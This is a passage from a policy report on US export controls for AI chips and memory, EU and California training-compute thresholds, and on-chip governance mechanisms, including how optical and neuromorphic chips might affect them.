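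Start-ups may find the new arrangement harder than Nvidia does. Holland & Knight report that foundries and packagers now need a license to transfer a designer's 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Only companies headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries can become authorized. Israel isn't one of those countries, so Israeli designers need full approval. Designers in Taiwan and the listed allied countries must also apply for full approval by December 31, 2026, a deadline that BIS extended in April (BIS 2026). After that date, applicants can count as authorized for only 180 days. The rule was meant to catch Chinese shell companies, but it also adds paperwork and uncertainty for newcomers that might compete with Nvidia.

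A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. Exporting it to China and other arms-embargoed countries requires a license. An HBM4 stack that delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second would be exempt only if its area were at least 819 square millimeters, about the size of a large GPU die. The paragraph doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor if the product's main function is processing, so BIS judges a finished accelerator by its arithmetic performance.

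It is unclear whether the export controls on HBM would cover High Bandwidth Flash, a stacked flash memory now in development that should read data as fast as HBM4. BIS's technical note describes HBM as including dynamic random access memory, which flash is not, but the word "including" could allow for other types of memory.

Export controls also cover the equipment used to make chips. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tightened the rules on chipmaking machines, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended them to more goods made abroad. In August 2025, BIS also ended license-free equipment shipments to foreign-owned chip factories in China. It said it would license what those factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade their technology.

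BIS wrote in 2023 that it hadn't meant its original controls to affect older "legacy" chips. But equipment for making them can still need a license if the buyer is on the Entity List. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for sending ion implanters through South Korea to a Chinese company, which was a violation because the company was on the list.

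The table compares three chips under these rules. The HBM and equipment rows assume that a company in China wants to make the chip itself.

| Control | Digital chip on 3 nm with HBM | Digital chip on 14 nm without HBM | Analog or optical chip on 28 nm without HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limits in 3A090 | Apply | Apply | Open |
| Foundry presumption | Applies | Applies, but is easier to overcome | Doesn't normally apply |
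| HBM control | Applies | No effect | No effect |
| Equipment controls | Strong | Still significant | Much weaker |

Groq's first chip belongs in the middle column because its 14 nm process, though old by commercial standards, still counts as advanced under the foundry rule.

The right-hand column is less certain than it looks, because a chip made on an old process may need a second chip made on a newer one. Feng and colleagues used 28 nm analog flash chips, each bonded to a 12 nm control chip that would make the foundry presumption apply again.

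Flat transistors create a gap in the density test too. A chip made entirely with them has an applicable die area of zero, so its density, which is TPP divided by that area, is undefined. The rule is most naturally read as restricting such a chip only if its TPP reaches 4,800. A buyer could then legally combine four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each to match an H100, which is the workaround BIS wanted to stop. The problem is theoretical so far, because old factories have trouble making efficient digital chips that fast.

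### Policy in December 2026

Chips above the thresholds can sometimes still go to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that the agency would refuse licenses for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. BIS now decides case by case. The applicant has to show that the sale won't reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. BIS also requires a laboratory in the United States to test each shipment and the applicant to list remote users from China and several other countries.

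The law firm Pillsbury reports that the government also announced a 25% tariff on advanced AI chips, exempting goods that support the American supply chain. Nvidia has permission to sell chips in China, but its business there hasn't recovered because Beijing still discourages purchases.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, is meant to limit this. An exporter needs a license if it knows chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries.

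A limit of 12 million TPP allows about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750. The same limit allows only about 325 Ironwood TPUs, so a Chinese customer gets no extra computing power by switching to a different make of accelerator.

That is enough for research or a modest commercial service, but too little for a frontier model. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took about 10²⁵ operations to train. At the limit, with 8-bit arithmetic and 30% utilization, the same run would take more than eight months.

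Splitting the work among several sites doesn't avoid the rule if the sites are linked and operate as one. The rule can also affect chips a data center already owns. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator needs authorization if it starts renting out more than the limit to Chinese companies after the chips arrive. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the required report is filed.

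The rule adds license requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. American companies' operations there are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that it had never enforced.

BIS may not have the power to regulate remote computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise cloud companies that providing computing capacity wasn't an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS now calls its remote-access rule a "logical extension" of existing controls, but a company challenging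 the rule could cite BIS's earlier position.

The House of Representatives passed that bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it was still a proposal in mid-November. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require security mechanisms on the chips themselves. The industry association SIA (2026) opposes it, arguing that the mechanisms are untested and might not be feasible. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

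A data center full of optical processors might avoid the remote-access rule. The rule covers only chips and computers that fall under 3A090 and its related entries, so the uncertainty about the word "digital" applies to it too.

### Should photonic chips be controlled early?

Silicon photonics means making optical components on silicon wafers, often with equipment from ordinary chip factories. China has a pilot production line for photonic chips, and a laboratory opened in Shanghai in June 2026. CSIS expects China to explore alternatives where American controls are weaker. Optical computing fits that description, though no optical chip can yet train a frontier model.

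A performance limit could affect optical designs very differently. Microsoft's experimental machine does 256 multiply-accumulate steps in about 20 nanoseconds at 9-bit precision. If BIS counted analog operations, its TPP would be about 0.23, roughly 1/20,000 of the limit. Artilux's planned chip would do 12,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 96,000, or 20 times the limit. BIS bases TPP on the highest speed a manufacturer advertises, so an optimistic figure could bring a chip under control before anyone had shown that it worked well.

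Supporters of early controls can argue that controls are easiest to apply before suppliers and expertise have spread. If BIS waited until a Chinese company sold a competitive optical accelerator, it would have little left to withhold. With early rules, investors and start-ups would also know which foreign sales they could count on.

But withholding technology works only if the other country needs it. BIS said in 2023 that its controls targeted "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and China didn't make. EUV machines fit that description well, but a comparable item in photonics is harder to name, especially if optical chips can be made in older factories. BIS would need to find a specific tool, material or component that China can't replace.

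Controls on tools and know-how would also be more burdensome than a limit on finished chips. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the United States. Published work and fundamental research are exempt, but a start-up developing a private design would need lawyers and perhaps licenses before it had a product. Much of the scientific knowledge would still reach China through published papers.

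A broad definition would also cover the wrong products. The same optical components carry data through telephone networks and between GPUs, and BIS has said it didn't intend its AI chip rules to cover telecommunications equipment. A control on "silicon photonic chips" could therefore restrict network suppliers and still not cover an analog computer made from another material.

The simplest change would be to remove the word "digital" from 3A090 and count each analog operation as 8 bits, as the 2022 rule did. 3A090 would then cover a chip like Artilux's if it reached the market, but not machines like Microsoft's. BIS could require a license to sell such a chip to China, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from designing and making one with its own technology.

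## Compute governance proposals: what depends on having few suppliers

Like export controls, many proposals for governing AI by national law or treaty rely on having few suppliers, though some rely on it much less than others. New chip designers would weaken relatively few of these proposals, while a chip that older factories could make would weaken more.

### Four properties of computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. Computing power is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s, for example, the US government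 tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Computing power is also quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, few firms make the chips, which strengthens the other three properties.

Sastry and colleagues warn that governments and companies could abuse control over compute. A government could use a chip registry or a remote off switch against its critics, and large companies could press regulators to keep newcomers out. Hackers might also take over the switch.

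Sastry and colleagues (2024) didn't expect unconventional chips to change much. They considered optical computing mostly speculative and thought brain-inspired chips would mainly be useful for inference and would still need the silicon supply chain. They added that better hardware wouldn't remove the need for computing power. That is true, but the computing power might come from different factories or be harder to detect.

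| Property | Rival digital accelerators | Digital chips without HBM or advanced packaging | Unconventional chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Little change | Little change | Weaker if they save a lot of energy in training |
| Excludable | More designers to regulate | Memory makers can't withhold a key part | Much weaker if older factories can make them |
| Quantifiable | No change | No change | Chip speed may be hard to define |
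| Few suppliers | More designers, same factories | Fewer essential suppliers, but still few foundries | Possibly many foundries |

### Training thresholds in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers partly by how much computation they used in training. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the EU presumes that a model is general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP and that it poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A developer that reaches the higher threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the EU postponed other parts of the Act in July, but not these rules.

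California's threshold is ten times the EU's upper one. Its law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers of such models must publish a transparency report and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

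### Two ways of counting

The European Commission (2025) lets developers count the operations from their hardware or from the model itself. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 35 days, or about 3.02 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and achieves 40% of it:

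20,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 3.02 million ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other method needs no information about the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. The 6 is there because each weight takes about two operations per token when the computer runs the model forward, and about four more when it works backward to correct the errors. If the developer in the example trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the result is the same:

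6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This shortcut is for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For a mixture of experts, the developer should count only the operations the model performs. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP based on the 48 billion weights it uses for each token, but 3.4 × 10²⁶ based on all 1.6 trillion. The first figure is correct, and it is almost exactly at the EU's upper threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so an honest estimate could fall on either side of the threshold.

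The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to 4-bit chips. The US export formula, by contrast, gives less weight to operations with fewer bits.

Inference can count toward a model's total too. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the Commission includes the computation for all 100. Unconventional chips could therefore add to a model's total even before they are capable of training one. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-weight model takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU's upper threshold. But the rules have a big gap, whatever chips the developer uses. When a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, the developer doesn't have to count the computation that trained the larger model.

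A serious weakness of counting from the model is that regulators have to trust the developer's figures. Ansari's (2026) review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check reported training compute. Hardware can at least provide an upper limit. Even at full speed, the 20,000 H100s in the example couldn't have done more than about 6 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in 35 days.

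### Do brain-inspired chips escape the thresholds?

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that FLOP thresholds can miss powerful systems on neuromorphic chips. These chips compute only when signals arrive, so they may perform few conventional operations. The main example is IBM's NorthPole. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, generating about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an H100.

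NorthPole is a poor example for this argument because it only ran inference, while the thresholds apply to training. The model it ran was an ordinary transformer, whose training compute depends on the number of weights and training tokens, not on the chip that later runs it. The efficiency figure also overstates NorthPole's advantage, because NorthPole processed 28 requests at a time and the H100 only one, which leaves most of a GPU idle.

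The same reply works for any chip that trains a conventional model. Moving the training run from GPUs to optical chips changes neither the number of weights nor the number of tokens, so the operation count stays the same. A developer might still argue that analog multiplications don't count under California's wording, because they are neither integer nor floating-point operations. Legislators could prevent this by defining operations by the model's mathematics instead of the chip's.

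Kashif and colleagues make a stronger argument about chips that keep learning while in use. Such a system has no final training token, and it may learn without the backward calculation that accounts for most of the factor of 6. Regulators would need another measure, and Kashif and colleagues suggest two: the energy a chip uses per answer and the share of a model's weights that have recently changed. Energy per answer measures a chip's efficiency, so it reveals little about how dangerous a model is. The share of changed weights is more promising, because regulators could tell from a sudden rise that the model is no longer the one they examined.

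Better algorithms are a more immediate problem for the thresholds than new chips. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. If California counts the operations the same way, these models fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's upper threshold to 10²⁶, which would also exclude these models there unless the Commission designated them on other grounds.

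### Mechanisms built into chips

A designer normally loses control of a chip after selling it. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features that would let a regulator check or limit how the buyer uses the chip. Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, including some that work outside the chip, and includes a rating of how close each is to use. The table lists six of them and shows whether each needs the chip designer's help.

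| Mechanism | Purpose | Readiness | Needs the designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Show who used which chips and for how long | Usable now | No |
| Cloud access control | Cut off customers who break the rules | Usable now | No |
| Location verification by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Yes |
| On-chip metering | Count the operations a chip performs | Needs research | Yes |
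| Remote disablement | Slow or stop a chip without a valid license | Needs research | Yes |
| Approval by several parties | Block a training run until all of them sign | Speculative | Yes |

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow down the position. The owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

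On-chip metering is harder. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, for a total of about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

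A meter designed for a GPU wouldn't work on an analog chip, where a whole array multiplies at once without separate instructions. Engineers could instead count how often the chip uses each array and multiply by the number of cells. This seems feasible, but somebody would have to develop and test it for every new kind of chip.

### One, five or fifty designers

If one company designed all accelerators, a government could negotiate a single mechanism with it, but a flaw in that mechanism would affect every accelerator. With fifty designers, a flaw would affect fewer chips, but at least one design would very likely be flawed. The table assumes that the designers have equal shares and that each design independently has a 5% chance of a serious flaw.

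| Designers | Chance that at least one design is flawed | Share of chips affected by one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 2% |

The average share of flawed chips is 5% in all three cases, but evaders who learn which design is flawed can seek it out, so having more designers makes it easier to get around the rules. However, a small designer may not make enough chips for a frontier training run.

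Today's market is closest to the middle row, but four of the five largest designers are American and the fifth is Huawei. A US law could therefore cover most of the world's accelerators, but a mechanism covering Huawei's chips would need China's agreement.

A shared security module would make it easier to regulate a larger number of chip designers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, discuss a separate "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and prove to outsiders what the chip had done. They point out that governments can't easily make other companies copy one manufacturer's security features, because these are often closely tied to the rest of its proprietary system. An open-source module could avoid this problem, though each designer would still have to connect it to their own chip, and inspectors would have to check each connection.

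### Foundries and data centers as control points

The foundry is a natural place to regulate many chip designers at once. TSMC's technology goes into nearly all the world's accelerators, so it could in principle report how many chips it makes for each customer and refuse designs without an approved security module. US export law already requires foundries to check advanced designs. Aarne and Petrie suggest going further, with an international registry of chip factories, random inspections and perhaps production machines that will make only an approved version of the security processor.

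A foundry can count the dies it makes, but it may not know who will use them, as Huawei's orders from TSMC through a shell company showed. A rule for foundries also wouldn't reach SMIC in China without Beijing's cooperation.

AI chips from older factories would be a bigger challenge for compute governance. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips below 14 nm in 2023. Many more can make 28 nm chips, and most of their output is not for AI. If a 28 nm analog chip could train frontier models, inspectors would have to find it among chips for cars and household appliances.

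Data center owners may be a better control point for everyday oversight than chip designers. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, whoever designed the chips. These companies can see from billing records that a customer used 20,000 accelerators for a month, and they can cut that customer off. Both measures are usable now, and neither depends on having few designers. But they don't cover companies that own their chips, and a customer can split its work among several cloud providers to stay below each one's reporting limit.

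### Detecting very efficient chips

Large data centers are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 in the world drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. Ansari rates power monitoring as usable now for finding large sites, but not for telling AI training apart from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this monitoring.

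More efficient chips could shrink these sites considerably. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilization. If each uses 1,400 watts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site would need about 46 megawatts.

| Energy efficiency compared with the H100 site | Power needed |
|---|---|
| Same | 46 megawatts |
| 2.5 times as high | 18 megawatts |
| 10 times as high | 4.6 megawatts |
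| 1,000 times as high | 46 kilowatts |

At 46 kilowatts, the site would be practically impossible to find by its power use. It would draw less than a third of the power used to train BLOOM, even though BLOOM needed only about a 170th as much computation. But if only the energy for multiplication fell by a factor of 1,000, the total might fall by a factor of just 2.5, and the site would still need 18 megawatts.

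As with cheaper chips, leading developers would probably use the gain to train larger models, so their sites would stay visible, while smaller developers would reach today's capabilities at sites that nobody notices. Power monitoring would therefore be more useful for watching the leaders than for stopping a particular dangerous capability from spreading.

New chips could also mislead analysts about sites they have already found. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger data center assumes it contains Ascend chips. If a similar building secretly contained chips ten times as efficient, such an estimate would be ten times too low. Software that recognizes AI training from a chip's activity has reached 95% accuracy in tests, but the signals it uses could look different on an optical or analog system.

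Less efficient alternatives make large clusters easier to spot because they use more electricity. Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, for example, need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same computing power.

### Is concentration good for safety?

Ansari argues that all hardware-level governance depends on only a few companies making the advanced chips, and that the time to use this advantage is limited. If work on metering began now, and the estimates for development and adoption are right, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may have a much larger chip industry. People who share this view have reason to worry about any technology that lets more factories make AI chips.

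Others see the concentration itself as a danger. Remote disablement would give the countries that control chip production, above all the United States, power over every country that imports chips. Ansari expects importing countries to resist this. Countries with little computing power would also have little say in how others used the system. As in China, fear of losing foreign chips could push countries to develop their own.

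Having few suppliers doesn't necessarily make them easier to regulate. A dominant supplier can afford more lobbyists, and a government that depends on its chips may hesitate to confront it. The American chip industry's association already opposes mandatory security mechanisms on chips.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of concentration in mind. Regulators gain little from Nvidia's large share as long as its rivals use the same foundry and most chips sit in a few companies' data centers. More competition among designers would make governance somewhat harder, but it wouldn't remove the main control points. Cheap chips from many older factories would weaken regulators' control much more, but they would also do the most to end countries' dependence on TSMC, so the goals of keeping control and ending that dependence conflict.

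If there were more frontier developers, the training thresholds would still apply to all of them, but regulators would have to inspect more companies' models and safety practices.

### Proposals that could serve both aims

A common security standard would let new designers enter the market without each inventing its own security mechanism. Aarne and Petrie, whose report ARIA commissioned, recommend open-source components that outside experts can examine. ARIA also funds unconventional chips, so it could ask its research teams to plan for a security module from the start. Governments would have to keep the standard free and certification quick, or the standard could become another fixed cost that start-ups, unlike Nvidia, can't afford.

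The standard could also divide control among countries. Aarne and Petrie describe a design with two guarantee processors, each made by a different bloc, which locks the chip if their outputs disagree. Neither bloc could secretly falsify the chip's reports on its own. They suggest that duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, or an extra $1,600 on a $32,000 GPU. Requiring several governments to agree before a chip is disabled remotely would make abuse harder, but if every government had a veto, one of them could block action against a real danger.

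Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year. California has started something similar, with its Department of Technology to advise from 2027 on redefining which models the law covers, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state also recommended new safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. Rules based on what a model can do would apply whatever chip it was trained on, though regulators would need reliable tests of its abilities.

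Governments could also ask for early notice of new substrates, the physical media in which chips compute. A designer might have to report the first time a new kind of chip trains a model with more than 10²³ FLOP. That is a hundredth of the EU's upper threshold, so regulators would have some time to work out how to count the chip's operations, where it can be made and how much power it needs. The report would be confidential, and the designer would not need a license. Companies in countries outside the scheme wouldn't report, but regulators could learn a good deal from the results that many groups working on these chips publish.
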